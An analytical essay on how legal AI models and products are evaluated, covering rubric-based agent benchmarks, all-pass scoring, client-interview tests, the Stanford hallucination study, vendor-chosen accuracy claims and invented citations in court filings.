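Benchmark makers can partly separate disagreement caused by grader error from disagreement caused by unsettled law. They can give a grader the same answer again some weeks later and treat any change in the mark as noise. They can also show two graders each other's reasons. If one has overlooked a statute, the disagreement should disappear. If both can still cite good authority, the law is probably unsettled on that point.

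Taking the majority answer from a panel works well when graders disagree because some of them made mistakes. If each grader is right 85% of the time and their mistakes are independent, the majority of a panel of three is right 94% of the time. But if graders disagree because the legal question is open, a majority vote only hides the disagreement. If 60% of competent lawyers would answer yes, a large enough panel will almost always say yes, and the benchmark will mark the other 40% wrong.

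Steging and Zbiegień list several ways to turn a split among experts into a label, each of which relies on an assumption that nobody can verify. They trained a model to predict the outcomes of fair-trial cases at the European Court of Human Rights, where seven judges usually vote, and found that the choice of method changed the model's predictions. Benchmark makers have a similar choice. The table shows four options for a yes-or-no question on which seven experts vote five to two for yes.

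| Method | Score for "yes" | Score for "no" | Assumption |
|---|---|---|---|
| Majority decides | 1 | 0 | The two dissenters are wrong |
| Keep only unanimous questions | Question dropped | Question dropped | Hard questions can be left out |
| Credit by share of votes | 0.71 | 0.29 | Votes measure how good an answer is |
| Accept any answer an expert gave | 1 | 1 | Every expert's answer is defensible |

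Graders agree closely partly because many careful benchmarks, including Legal Research Bench, drop questions on which lawyers disagree. Lee's group likewise used only judgments whose outcome the law fully determined, which helps explain their high α. Vals AI acknowledges that Legal Research Bench therefore leaves out strategy, negotiation and judgement under uncertainty.

Accepting several answers lets a benchmark keep its hard questions, but a model can then earn full marks for the conclusion by guessing, so the grade has to depend on the reasoning. The contracts study gives some hope that this can work, because its professors agreed most on policy questions, such as why courts disfavour punitive damages in contract cases, although these have no single right conclusion. Lawyers can apparently recognise a good argument without agreeing on its conclusion.

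A benchmark can also give credit for stating that the law is unsettled. Legal Research Bench has 27 questions on whether courts agree about a point, so "they disagree" can be an objectively correct answer. The thirteen models in the paper passed only 17.9% of these, compared with 27.2% of all questions, but with so few questions the gap could be due to chance. *How Do LLMs Understand Legal Philosophy?* (2026) lets models answer "Unknown/Hard to Say". Every model it tested chose this option more often when the three human annotators split two to one than when they were unanimous, and most often when all three answered differently. Models therefore have some ability to recognize contested questions.

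If a benchmark gives credit for expressing uncertainty, a model can earn it on every question by calling them all difficult. The benchmark must therefore also include settled questions on which hedging loses points, because a tenant whose landlord has clearly missed the deadline for returning a deposit needs to be told so.

Graders have to use judgement to decide when a hedge deserves credit. In a case that Raina and colleagues examined, about photocopies that a Turkish prison had withheld from an inmate, GPT-5.4 wrote that the facts "strongly" supported a finding of unlawfulness but did not commit to one. It got a low mark for vagueness because the Court had stated firmly that the measure had a legal basis. The mark was partly deserved, because GPT-5.4 had relied on a Turkish ruling that a higher court had overturned. But the Court was firm because the parties' submissions showed that nobody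 disputed the legal basis. GPT-5.4 had not received those submissions, and a lawyer with the same file might well have hedged too.

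## Tests that imitate legal work

Exam questions come with the relevant facts picked out, usually in a paragraph or two, while lawyers have to find the facts in files and in conversations with clients who leave things out. In 2026 several groups published benchmarks that reproduce this part of the job, either by giving an agent a folder of documents or by having a model question a client.

### Harvey's Legal Agent Benchmark

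Harvey's benchmark is by far the largest of these, with over 75,000 rubric points for 1,250 tasks in 24 areas of law. In instructions that average fifty words, Grupen and colleagues describe what a partner wants done but not how to do it.

In the takeover task, the folder holds eight important contracts along with papers that may not matter, such as an annual report and a deferred compensation plan. Some rubric points are easy to meet, such as noticing that a licence stops being exclusive once the company changes hands. Others require the agent to add up total financial exposure or reconcile contracts that define a change of control differently. The tasks are based on real client matters, but Harvey's team generates the documents and scenarios with a pipeline it built to produce them in large numbers.

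*Initial Results on Legal Agent Benchmark* (Grupen, Pereyra and Pereyra, 2026) reports the first scores, published in May, on private tasks that mirror the public ones. Claude Opus 4.7 came first, passing 7.1% of the tasks at about $50.90 and 22 minutes each. GPT-5.5 passed 2.1%. When the researchers split the areas of law into three equal groups, GPT-5.5 led in work for regulated and emerging companies, Claude Opus 4.7 in corporate transactions and funds, and Claude Sonnet 4.6 in privacy, tax and private-client work. They conclude that no single model is enough for a law firm.

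The evidence for that conclusion is weak. The published percentages are consistent with a set of 120 tasks, the size of the private set that later testers used. On 120 tasks, GPT-5.5's score, the highest in its group, amounts to two or three passes, so one lucky pass could have changed the order.

In the researchers' analysis of how agents work, agents that revised a draft after checking it scored 1.5 points higher on average, and agents that never reviewed their drafts scored 1.2 points lower. But Claude Opus 4.7 corrected itself the most and also scored highest, so these figures can't separate the effect of revising from the effect of being a better model.

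Two other companies have since run the private tasks. Artificial Analysis' *Announcing Harvey LAB-AA* (2026) reports a run in July, and Vals AI published another in the autumn.

| Run | Best model | Points met | Tasks passed | LLM judges |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grupen and colleagues, May | Claude Opus 4.7 | – | 7.1% | Several model families, averaged |
| Artificial Analysis, July | Claude Fable 5 | 93.6% | 14.2% | Gemini 3.1 Pro |
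| Vals AI, autumn | Gemini 4 Argon | 96.3% | 27.1% | GPT-5.5 and Claude Sonnet 4.6, averaged |

The best score nearly quadrupled in about half a year, but the testing conditions changed along with the models. Artificial Analysis gave agents only a simple code tool and required the exact file name the task specified, so a correct memo saved under another name would fail. Harvey's software ended a run when an agent had taken in more text than the model could hold, and Vals AI changed it to compress the earlier material instead. Vals AI also found that the judges couldn't see tracked changes in Word documents, so an agent that had marked up a contract properly would have failed.

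The 17 impossible rubric points that Harvey removed can explain only a little of the rise. Even if each had blocked a different task, or 14% of the set in total, removing them would have raised the 7.1% score to only about 8.3%. Most of the remaining rise probably comes from better models, but the exact split between better models and better software can't be calculated because none of the five models that Harvey named in May appears in Vals AI's table.

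Costs have also fallen sharply. In Vals AI's run, MiMo V2.6 Flash passed 13.3% of the tasks at nine cents a task, compared with $10.55 a task for Gemini 4 Argon.

Harvey has a commercial interest in these results. It was worth $11 billion when it launched the benchmark, according to LawNext's *Some Thoughts on Harvey's Launch of LAB, an Open-Source, Long-Horizon Benchmark* (2026), and it now trains models as well as selling software. Its first model, Tenet, is built from Kimi K3, an open Chinese model. Fireworks AI, which helped with the training, reports in *Post-Training Kimi K3 with Harvey for Long-Horizon Legal Work* that Tenet completes almost twice as many held-out tasks from the benchmark as Kimi K3. Kimi K3 passed 12.9% on Vals AI's run, so a similar gain would put Tenet close to the leaders.

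The same training caused no significant drop in scores on legal knowledge tests. If those scores stayed about the same while the number of completed tasks nearly doubled, a buyer who looked only at knowledge tests would have missed the improvement.

Training on a benchmark also weakens it as a measure. Harvey's rubric points can serve as reward signals, and a model trained on such tasks could learn how their authors tend to hide problems in a folder. It would then do better on held-out tasks made the same way without improving as much on a real firm's files. Fireworks AI reports that Tenet also improved on agent benchmarks that were not used in its training, so at least part of the gain seems to be general.

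### The arithmetic of all-pass scores

If a model meets each rubric point with probability *p* and its misses fall at random, it passes a task with *n* points with probability

P = pⁿ

With a 96% success rate per point and 60 points per task, which is the average in Harvey's public tasks, P is about 9%. Passing half the tasks would require 98.9% per point, and passing nine in ten would require 99.8%. Under this formula, going from 96% to 99% per point raises the pass rate from 9% to 55%.

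The leader on Vals AI's run isn't the only model that passes more tasks than the formula predicts.

| Model | Points met | Tasks passed if misses were random | Tasks actually passed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 4 Argon | 96.3% | 10% | 27% |
| Wonder | 96.0% | 9% | 24% |
| Gemini 4 Carbon | 94.8% | 4% | 18% |
| Grok 4.7 | 93.7% | 2% | 18% |
| Kimi K3 | 93.5% | 2% | 13% |

One reason is that agents lose points in groups. In the takeover task, each of the nine planted issues is worth four to nine points, so an agent that overlooks one contract loses several points at once. Under all-pass marking, an agent fails the task whether it loses one point or several. Rubrics also differ in length, and the short ones are easier to complete.

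Counting issues instead of points gives a better idea of what 27% means. If every task had nine issues, and an agent had the same independent chance of handling each one flawlessly, it would need to handle about 86% of issues flawlessly to pass 27% of tasks. Gemini 4 Argon misses only 3.7% of all points, so it would lose about a quarter of the points on each issue it gets wrong, or one or two out of six. On this rough model, when the agent gets an issue wrong, it has usually found the problem but got a detail wrong.

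None of the three runs includes scores for lawyers. An associate who met 98% of the points, with random misses, would pass only about 30% of 60-point tasks. A 27% pass rate therefore does not prove that an agent does worse than an associate, although people often read it that way. Having associates do a few dozen of the tasks, marked by the same judges, would show whether it does.

### All-pass or partial credit

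Grupen and colleagues defend all-pass marking by pointing to the risk to the client. In their view, a report that identifies eight of ten risks in a deal is not 80% useful, because a missed risk could change the price or come to light after the deal has closed.

The need for review strengthens their case. If a memo covers 59 of 60 required points, adding the missing one might take ten minutes, but the reviewing lawyer doesn't know which one it is. Finding it can mean rereading the contracts, which is most of the work the agent was supposed to save.

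Still, some omissions that fail an answer under all-pass marking are more serious than others. Harvey's rubrics cover severity ratings and formatting choices, so a report fails for poor formatting, which partners routinely correct in associates' drafts, just as it does for ignoring a contract. On Legal Research Bench, the lawyers who wrote the rubrics included only elements that a correct answer must contain, so a failure there is better evidence that something important is wrong.

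All-pass marking also hides differences between weaker models. In July, 13 of the 28 models that Artificial Analysis tested passed no tasks, so they all received the same score. The share of points met still separates models. For example, Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite met 31.1% of points and Claude Sonnet 5 met 90.1%.

A good compromise would be to grade all-or-nothing on points where an error could hurt a client and give partial credit for the rest. Until benchmark makers do this, buyers can choose a score based on how they will use the output. The all-pass score is the relevant one if nobody will check the work, but the share of points met is a better guide to the time saved if a lawyer will rework every draft.

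Even under all-pass marking, a perfect rubric score doesn't prove that the work is good. Thomson Reuters argues that pass-or-fail points can miss a real citation attached to a claim it doesn't support. A rubric that lists only what an answer must contain can also miss errors such as an invented deadline in an otherwise complete memo.

### Question scores and research scores

Vals AI publishes results for both LegalBench, which asks short legal questions, and Legal Research Bench, where agents search for sources and write an answer. Of the models in the top 38 places on its LegalBench table, 27 also appear on its Legal Research Bench table, so their results on the two can be compared.

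A rank correlation measures how similar two rankings are. It is 1 if the order is the same and about 0 if the rankings are unrelated. If *d* is the difference between a model's two ranks and *n* is the number of models,

r = 1 − 6 Σd² / (n(n² − 1))

For the 25 models with the highest LegalBench scores, the rank correlation between the two lists is 0.38. Adding the other two models, Qwen 3.6 Plus and Gemini 3.5 Flash Lite, raises it to 0.51 because they come last on both lists. With 27 models, the plausible range for the correlation is roughly 0.15 to 0.75. The two rankings are probably related, but a buyer who chose a research tool by its LegalBench rank would often choose badly.

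These are some of the clearest mismatches.

| Model | LegalBench | Legal Research Bench |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 87.4% | 20.7% |
| GLM 5.3 | 84.8% | 49.0% |
| Grok 4.3 | 84.5% | 15.4% |
| Grok 4.7 | 84.4% | 47.1% |

The two Grok models come from the same developer and score almost the same on LegalBench, but the newer one passes three times as many research questions. LegalBench scores did not reflect any progress between the two versions in finding and combining sources.

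Google's models account for much of the disagreement between the rankings. Gemini 3.1 Pro and three smaller Gemini models are among the top ten of the 27 on LegalBench but among the bottom eleven on research. They took three to five minutes on each research question, while Gemini 4 Argon, which does well on both lists, took half an hour. Time can't be the whole explanation, because Muse Spark 1.3 Max ties for second place on research and took about five minutes a question. Among the 20 models not made by Google, the correlation is 0.70. It is easy to raise a correlation by dropping models after seeing the results, so this figure mainly shows how much r depends on which models are in the sample.

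r would be higher in a fairer comparison. The 25 models score between 84.4% and 88.6% on LegalBench, but between 15.4% and 55.3% on research. When LegalBench scores are this close, small chance differences in wording or scoring can move a model several places. All 27 models also come from the top quarter of the 149 on LegalBench. A sample with many weak models would show a higher correlation, since models that fail at simple questions usually fail at research too.

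The two tests also differ in scoring and in the tools they allow. Vals AI updated the tables five weeks apart and may have run the same model with different settings.

The same calculation gives r = 0.71 for the two tests that imitate legal work, Legal Research Bench and Vals AI's run of Harvey's tasks, across the 32 models they share. This figure isn't directly comparable with 0.51 or 0.38, because this set of models includes weaker ones. Still, the correlation suggests that skills like planning and persistence help with both kinds of work.

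There are large exceptions even here. Claude Opus 5.5 ranks eighth of 91 on legal research but 21st of 33 on Harvey's tasks, passing 9.2% of them. Muse Spark Open ranks 40th on research but second on Harvey's tasks, passing 25%. Although both tests involve long, realistic assignments, a firm that wants an agent to review deal files should not rely on a research score.

### When the client leaves out a fact

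People who ask for legal help rarely know which facts matter. Sehwag (2026), in *Scale and Singapore's IMDA Advance AI Evaluation with New Legal Reasoning Benchmark*, gives the example of a driver caught speeding on a Singapore expressway who wants to know the penalty. The penalty depends on the type of vehicle, the speed and the demerit points the driver already has, all of which an exam question would state.

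Scale AI, which builds evaluations and training data for AI developers, and the Singapore government's Infocomm Media Development Authority (IMDA) created SG-LegalClarify to test whether models ask for such facts. Legal professionals wrote 1,100 questions in ten areas of Singapore law. They deliberately left out information that the answer depends on in 760 of them and paired each of these with a complete version, for a total of 1,860 scenarios. The model can question a simulated user before it answers. Researchers can use the pairs to compare how a model does when it has to collect the facts and when it gets them at the start.

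The 19 models met an average of 53.8% of the mandatory rubric points without web search and 63.0% with it. The best model reached 69.8% and 77.8%. Models often didn't notice that something was missing:

- In about 39% of the scenarios with missing facts, they asked nothing.
- On average, they asked about only 39% of the facts that the legal experts considered relevant.
- In about 28% of the scenarios that were already complete, they asked unnecessary questions.

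The first figure isn't purely a failure rate, because a model that sets out the penalty for each type of vehicle and speed might help the driver as much as one that asks for those facts. Listing the possibilities works when one or two facts are missing, but the number of combinations grows quickly, and an answer that covers eight of them leaves the reader to work out which one applies, as a lawyer would.

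Models with web search often failed to reach the correct conclusion even after asking about every missing fact. In these cases, they were correct 55.6% of the time, wrong 32.1% of the time, and gave no conclusion 12.3% of the time, so more than a third of their definite conclusions were wrong. Weak knowledge of the rules is a likely cause, since models with search earned only 56.5% of the points for recalling the right law.

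An exam score can't reveal the first of these weaknesses, because the exam's author has already asked the questions, and it can reveal the second only for the exam's jurisdiction. Singapore, for example, combines English common law with its own statutes, and a model can know the general doctrine but miss the local exception.

### Interviews and drafting

The Chinese benchmark *PLawBench* (Shi, Liu and colleagues, 2026) includes clients who mislead. Its 850 questions, adapted from actual cases and accompanied by about 12,500 rubric points, cover three stages of a lawyer's work: consulting with a member of the public, analysing the case, and drafting a document such as a statement of claims. Nearly half of its authors work at Alibaba, which makes the Qwen models.

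In the consultation tasks, the client may be vague or emotional and may conceal unfavourable details. For example, somebody who has lost money may say they were "defrauded" when the facts fit illegal fundraising and lack the legal elements of fraud. The model earns each rubric point by asking about a decisive fact that the client hasn't mentioned. A model that accepts the client's label will ask about the wrong offence and lose most of the points.

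In the case analysis tasks, answers earn marks for the steps of the reasoning as well as for the conclusion. In one example, a couple divorce on paper to qualify to buy a home and keep their public rental flat, but they go on living together, and then a dispute arises over lottery winnings. Shi's group discuss an answer that gets all ten marks for concluding that each of them owns half. It gets only ten of 20 for the facts, partly because it never mentions why they divorced, and five of 20 for the statutes, for a total of 49 of 80. A judge model without the rubric gave the same answer 76.5.

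This answer would have received full credit on a multiple-choice question about the winnings. The couple might care only about the conclusion if nobody disputes it, but a lawyer defending the 50-50 split in court needs the statute and the reason for the divorce.

Shi's group tested ten models, and none performed strongly. This probably understates what current models can do, because the field has advanced quickly within the year. The tasks will probably stay useful longer than the scores, because remembering more law doesn't make a model question a client's story.

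### Directing people to local help

EconoTimes' *AI Legal Benchmark Finds Local Referrals Lag Behind Legal Explanations* (2026) describes a study by Vals AI and NextLadder Ventures that tested 23 models as a first contact for people with civil legal problems. Legal aid experts helped write 504 scenarios under the law of six American states, and the published results use half of them. GPT-5 played the person who needed help. The models could search the web and ask follow-up questions, and an automated evaluator graded each conversation against experts' rubrics.

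The models met 78% to 87% of the rubric points for explaining legal concepts. When a task called for a specific service, such as a legal aid group or a court's self-help center, they met only 30% to 50%. They tended to name a national directory instead, and 21 of the 23 models did so in at least 70% of their final answers. The user still has to find out which of the listed programs covers their county and kind of problem.

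Vals AI set 80% of all points as the threshold for a dependable first contact, and no model reached it. Qwen 3.8 Max came closest with 76.4%, but its lead over the next two models was within the margin of error.

Local referrals are hard for a different reason than legal doctrine. Eviction law appears in statutes, court decisions and thousands of web pages, but the opening hours and income limits of a county's legal aid office may appear on one page, which changes whenever the office's funding does. Since the models could search the web, better memory alone won't close the gap. A directory that local organisations keep up to date would probably help more, and it would help every model equally.

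A correct referral may also fail to get someone a lawyer. EconoTimes cites a 2022 study by the Legal Services Corporation, which funds legal aid in the United States, that found legal aid organisations turned away 49% of the requests they received. The benchmark gives the same credit whether or not the office named has room for another client.

### How the imitations differ from real matters

Each of these tests imitates one part of legal work and simplifies the rest. In Vals AI's run of Harvey's tasks, agents have a folder of files but no internet access, so they can't check whether a statute in the file is still current. On Legal Research Bench, agents can search for law, but the question states the facts. A memo on a real takeover requires both finding the facts in the files and researching the law, and a mistake in reading the contracts can lead an agent to research the wrong legal question.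 Scores from the two tests therefore can't be combined to predict how often an agent would complete the whole assignment.

The problems in the folders are also planted, so an agent that assumes every folder contains several serious issues will do well on such a benchmark. In an ordinary review, most contracts may be harmless, and an agent that flags them all wastes the time of the lawyers who have to check. Testing for this would require some folders without problems and rubrics that deduct points for false alarms.

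Simulated clients are easier to interview than real ones. A language model playing a tenant has the facts in its instructions and can state them clearly. A real tenant may have thrown away the notice, remember the wrong date, or be too embarrassed to mention the unpaid rent. PLawBench's misleading accounts reproduce some of this, but each client conceals a fact chosen in advance. To find out how much the difference matters, researchers could have the same models interview people with recent legal problems and compare the information gathered with that from simulated clients.

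The benchmark agents also submit their work only once. An associate usually gets comments from a partner and revises the draft, sometimes after the other side has changed its offer. An agent that responds well to comments could be more useful to a firm than one that writes a slightly better first draft, but an all-pass score on first drafts would rank it lower.

The lawyers' reference answers on Legal Research Bench average 536 words, and most models write far more, according to Vals AI. The benchmark does not deduct points for length, but a supervising lawyer has to check everything the agent writes.

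## Evidence from products in use, and who produces it

Most benchmarks test a model, but many lawyers use products that combine a model with a publisher's database. These products typically use retrieval-augmented generation, in which a search engine finds relevant documents and the model writes an answer from them. A strong model can still give a bad answer if the search finds the wrong case, so buyers also need tests of the products.

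### The Stanford test of legal research tools

Magesh, Surani and colleagues (2025), in *Hallucination-Free?*, ran the best-known test of this kind. Publishers had advertised their tools as avoiding "hallucinations", the false statements that language models make up. The researchers, most of them at Stanford, wrote or collected 202 questions and registered them publicly before running any, so they couldn't afterwards pick the ones that produced errors. The set had four parts:

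- 80 general research questions, including 20 from a bar exam course
- 70 questions about a particular court or a recent change in the law
- 22 questions with a false premise, such as a request for a case holding that a pedestrian can steal sunlight from solar panels
- 30 questions about simple facts, such as who wrote an opinion

An answer counted as a hallucination if it contained a false statement or cited a source that didn't support what it said. For example, an answer that correctly says the US Constitution protects same-sex marriage but cites *Miranda v. Arizona*, a case about police questioning, would count as a hallucination. Refusals and correct answers without sources counted as incomplete. The researchers graded every answer by hand, and a second grader agreed with the first on 85% of a sample of 48 answers (κ = 0.77).

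The researchers ran the questions between March and May 2024. The table's last column leaves out incomplete answers. The published figures for Ask Practical Law AI don't quite add up to 100%, which is why the table gives ranges.

| Product | Accurate | Incomplete | Hallucinated | Hallucinated, without incomplete answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lexis+ AI | 65% | 18% | 17% | 21% |
| Westlaw AI-Assisted Research | 42% | 25% | 33% | 44% |
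| Ask Practical Law AI | 19% | 62% | 17–19% | 45–50% |

All three hallucinated less than GPT-4 did without a database. Ask Practical Law AI looks about as safe as Lexis+ AI in the fourth column only because it so often failed to give a complete answer.

Westlaw's answers averaged 350 words and Lexis's 219, so Westlaw's tool had more chances to make a mistake. If errors occurred at a constant rate per word, making Lexis's answers as long as Westlaw's would have raised the share containing an error from 21% to about 31%. Length would then explain less than half of the gap between the two tools.

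The first version of the study covered Ask Practical Law AI but not Westlaw's main research tool. According to *AI on Trial*, Thomson Reuters objected that Ask Practical Law AI searches only its library of practical guides. The company gave the researchers access to the Westlaw tool only after that version came out, according to LawSites' *In Redo of Its Study, Stanford Finds Westlaw's AI Hallucinates* (2024).

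LexisNexis (2024) told customers that it promised linked citations free of hallucinations, "not perfection." That promise is compatible with the study's results, because a link can lead to a real document that doesn't support the answer. When the researchers asked about notable opinions by Judge Luther A. Wilgarten, who never existed, Lexis+ AI named a real case by another judge.

### What has changed since 2024

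These error rates are out of date. LLRX's *"Hallucinations" by West & Lexis AI?* notes that the study predates LexisNexis's Protégé, released in January 2025, and Westlaw's CoCounsel, released that August. There doesn't seem to be an equally broad independent test of the newer products. Vals AI's October 2025 comparison with lawyers did not include the market leaders. *From Process to Evidence* (2026), a review of such studies, finds that the studies appear slowly and measure different things.

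A narrower test suggests that the old kind of error persisted. *Benchmarking Legal RAG* examined a Westlaw AI tool on state unemployment insurance law. The tool wrongly reported 16 times that a state lets employers make voluntary contributions to reduce their tax rate. For Alabama and Florida, it cited rules about how to appeal a rate. For Virginia, it answered yes, citing "general practice", while stating that the statutes didn't mention the deadline in question. All 16 errors concern one topic, so they are weak evidence of how often the tool is wrong overall.

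Users have noticed the same problem. A public defender interviewed for *How Can AI Augment Access to Justice?* (2025) asked an AI tool about temporary insanity in Missouri and found that the case it cited did not say what the tool claimed. One lawyer's experience can't establish an error rate either, but this kind of error is hard to catch without reading the case.

### Why one tool had error rates of 33% and 10%

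Thomson Reuters disputed the result for Westlaw's tool. Mike Dahn, its head of Westlaw product management, wrote that internal tests showed about 90% accuracy "based on how our customers use it". In those tests, two lawyers graded each answer to hundreds of real research questions, and a more senior lawyer settled disagreements. Dahn suggested that the Stanford questions included types that customers rarely ask.

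Both figures could be right. If a hypothetical tool makes mistakes on 8% of routine questions and 45% of hard ones, its error rate is about 33% on a test where two thirds of the questions are hard, and about 10% where one in 20 is hard. Magesh's group deliberately chose difficult questions, because lawyers most need research tools for those, and they say their figure doesn't estimate the error rate in everyday use.

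The mix of question types probably doesn't fully explain the difference, because hallucination rates were also high on the general research questions. The grading may have differed too. Thomson Reuters did not say whether a correct answer with an irrelevant citation counted as accurate. If it counted incomplete answers as inaccurate, the comparable Stanford figure is 58%, not 33%.

Thomson Reuters published neither its questions nor its answers, so nobody outside the company could tell whether the difference between its results and Stanford's came from the questions or the grading. The company could have found out by having its own lawyers grade the tool's answers to the Stanford questions. If they too had found errors in about a third of the answers, the difference would have come from the questions. If they had found far fewer, at least part of the difference would have come from the grading.

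### Scores that vendors choose

A vendor can also advertise a high score on an easy public test. Paxton AI, which sells legal research software, reported 94% accuracy for its citator, a tool that tells lawyers whether a past decision is still good law. The test was to decide whether each of 2,400 sentences from court opinions overruled an earlier case.

*When Does Pretraining Help?* (2021), the paper that released the sentences, calls this the easiest of its three tasks. Attorneys picked out the overruling sentences, and the rest were random. One sentence says that the court disapproves another court's decisions, while another is about a syringe in a purse, so a program can rely mostly on words like "overrule" and "disapprove". Guha, Zhang and colleagues say in *There is no free benchmark* (PNAS, July 2026) that even a model that only counts words scores almost perfectly. In the 2021 paper,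 a small neural network had an F1 score of 0.91 and a standard language model of the time had 0.96, slightly above Paxton's 0.94 to 0.95.

About half of the test sentences overrule a case, but fewer than 1% of real decisions do. Paxton's tool caught 99% of the overruling sentences and wrongly flagged 10% of the others. If it flagged decisions at those rates and one in 100 overruled a case, about one flag in 11 would be correct.

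A more useful figure in the same announcement comes from Paxton's own test, in which the tool had to review all the later decisions citing a case. The tool's accuracy was 86%, and it missed 17% of the cases that called for caution.

Guha and colleagues direct their criticism at the headline of another Paxton announcement, about a different test. Paxton AI reported 93.82% accuracy on that test's 1,600 tasks, such as checking whether a case exists or naming the court that decided it. The figure leaves out the 11.4% of tasks that the tool declined to answer. Counting those, the tool answered 83.3% correctly. Paxton also excluded three types of task. It disclosed all of this below the headline.

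In March 2026, Descrybe (2026) tested its own product and three chatbots on a published 200-question practice exam for the multiple-choice part of the American bar exam. Its product answered all 200 questions correctly, while ChatGPT 5.2 got 187, Gemini 3 Pro 184 and Claude Opus 4.5 177. Descrybe concedes that any of the systems may have seen the questions in training. Bar exam questions also don't measure how well a product searches for law.

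Descrybe's data are evidence against its conclusion that checking one chatbot against another is unreliable. The test had 40 questions that at least one of the three chatbots missed, but only one that all three missed. A lawyer who asked all three would therefore have seen them disagree on the other 39.

Vendors can also choose which figures from independent tests to advertise. After Vals AI's research comparison, Alexi advertised 80% accuracy against the lawyers' 71%. LawNext reported that all four AI products were within four points of each other on the overall score.

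### Invented citations in court

The most visible evidence of errors in use comes from court filings that cite cases an AI system made up. In *Mata v. Avianca* (2023), a New York judge sanctioned two lawyers for a brief citing cases ChatGPT had invented. Guha and colleagues counted more than 120 such incidents in an article submitted in May 2025. By July 2026 the number was over 1,700, according to Stanford HAI's *Legal AI’s Legibility Problem* (2026). Hicks (2026), in *How to Check AI’s Legal Work Against Real Court Records*, reports more than 2,000 court decisions in November, from a database kept by the researcher Damien Charlotin. Most of these decisions involve people representing themselves.

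These counts show that invented cases are common enough to burden courts, but they can't be turned into an error rate because nobody knows how many filings people prepared with AI or how many invented cases went unnoticed. The increase could come from worse tools, wider use, or more alert judges. The count could rise even as tools improved if use grew fast enough. It also depends on whether people check their work, since an invented case reaches a judge only if the person filing it didn't look it up.

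Counting invented cases also misses citations to real cases that don't support the argument. *Legal LLM Hallucination Should Be Evaluated as Failure of Legal Warrant* (2026) therefore proposes checking whether each important claim has an authority that supports it in the right jurisdiction and at the right date. These checks take much longer than confirming that a case exists, and the answer is sometimes debatable.

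### Who could test the products

Guha and colleagues argue that evidence is scarce because of the incentives of the people who could produce it. Anyone who builds a benchmark makes six choices: the task, the test items, the way to run the systems, what to measure, which systems to include, and how much to publish. Each choice can change the result. For example, Google reported that its Gemini model beat GPT-4 on MMLU, but Google had used an unusual prompting method, and GPT-4 scored higher when both models were tested under the same conditions.

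The table summarises how they see the four groups that could run tests.

| Group | Advantages | Obstacles |
|---|---|---|
| Vendors | Money, technical skill, access to the products | Gain from flattering tests; often can't see how clients use the tools |
| Law firms | Know how lawyers use the tools | Compete with each other, so they keep results private |
| Academics | Technical skill, no product to sell | Little money or access; few rewards for repeating a test |
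| Public bodies | A duty to serve everyone | Little technical expertise |

Academics can have commercial ties too. According to the article's disclosures, Guha once consulted for Casetext, a legal AI company that Thomson Reuters later bought, and another author advises AI companies.

Journals usually expect academics to release their benchmark data, which lets others find mistakes, as Gema's group did with MMLU. But releasing the data risks contamination. As a compromise, Vals AI keeps half of the Legal Research Bench questions private, so outsiders can't check the answers to those.

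Guha and colleagues recommend that a sponsor with a large budget fund an independent institution to test products regularly on private data. Their example is the US National Institute of Standards and Technology, which has evaluated face recognition this way since 1994. Testing legal products would be harder because the questions would need versions for many jurisdictions and constant updating.

With a medium budget, a consortium could divide the work. Public bodies would choose the tasks, academics would design the tests, and law firms would supply money and lawyers. The firms might favour the tools they use, and they might want to delay publication so that competitors don't benefit for free. Thomson Reuters proposed a consortium with the Stanford group in 2024, but did not opt in to Vals AI's research comparison the following year.

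With a small budget, they would fund narrow tests of tools for people who can't afford a lawyer, in areas such as housing and child custody. Law firms can do some of their own testing, but a tenant can't. The study of 23 models by Vals AI and NextLadder Ventures, which EconoTimes reported in November 2026, comes close to this proposal, although an evaluation company ran it instead of academics.

Two parts of the argument are now out of date. Guha and colleagues wrote that no public benchmark covered legal research questions, but Legal Research Bench now does. They also assumed that people must grade the answers by hand, but an LLM judge now grades that benchmark's rubric points about as consistently as an attorney. This has made testing cheaper, but mainly for models that anyone can buy access to, because many commercial legal products remain closed to outside researchers.

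### Getting an answer and checking it

Vendors object that accuracy tests measure only half of the process. In Above the Law's *Beauty Is In The AI Of The Beholder*, Raghu Ramanathan, a president at Thomson Reuters, argues that lawyers have to check every answer, so what matters is how quickly they arrive at a correct one. He gives a hypothetical example in which the less accurate of two tools is clearly better. The first tool is accurate 95% of the time, takes 25 minutes to check, and leads to a correct final answer 97% of the time. The second is accurate 85% of the time, takes 15 minutes to check, and leads to a correct final answer every time.

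The example works because of an assumption about how many mistakes the lawyers catch. If *a* is the tool's accuracy and *d* is the share of its mistakes that the lawyer finds and corrects, the final accuracy is

F = a + (1 − a) · d

The first tool reaches 97% if lawyers catch 40% of its mistakes, but the second reaches 100% only if they catch all of them. If they caught 40% of the second tool's mistakes, it would reach 91%. They would have to catch 80% for it to match the first tool's 97%.

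A less accurate tool could have a higher catch rate if it links each claim to the relevant passage, or if its mistakes are more obvious. Lawyers may also check less carefully when a tool is usually right. But the errors in the Stanford test were often hard to catch. Dahn wrote that users can typically identify inaccurate answers quickly with Westlaw's citator, which marks overruled cases. Magesh's group found that Westlaw's AI tool sometimes stated a rule from an overruled case without citing the case, which left the lawyer no citation to look up. This may happen because the software suppresses citations that carry a warning flag.

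Ramanathan is right that a tool's accuracy alone doesn't determine its value to a lawyer. Accuracy matters much more to people without legal training, who may be unable to check an answer. For them *d* is close to zero, so the final accuracy is little better than the tool's own.

Researchers could measure *d* and the time spent for lawyers by giving them the same questions with different tools. A second group of lawyers using the AI products would have provided the numbers missing from Vals AI's research comparison.
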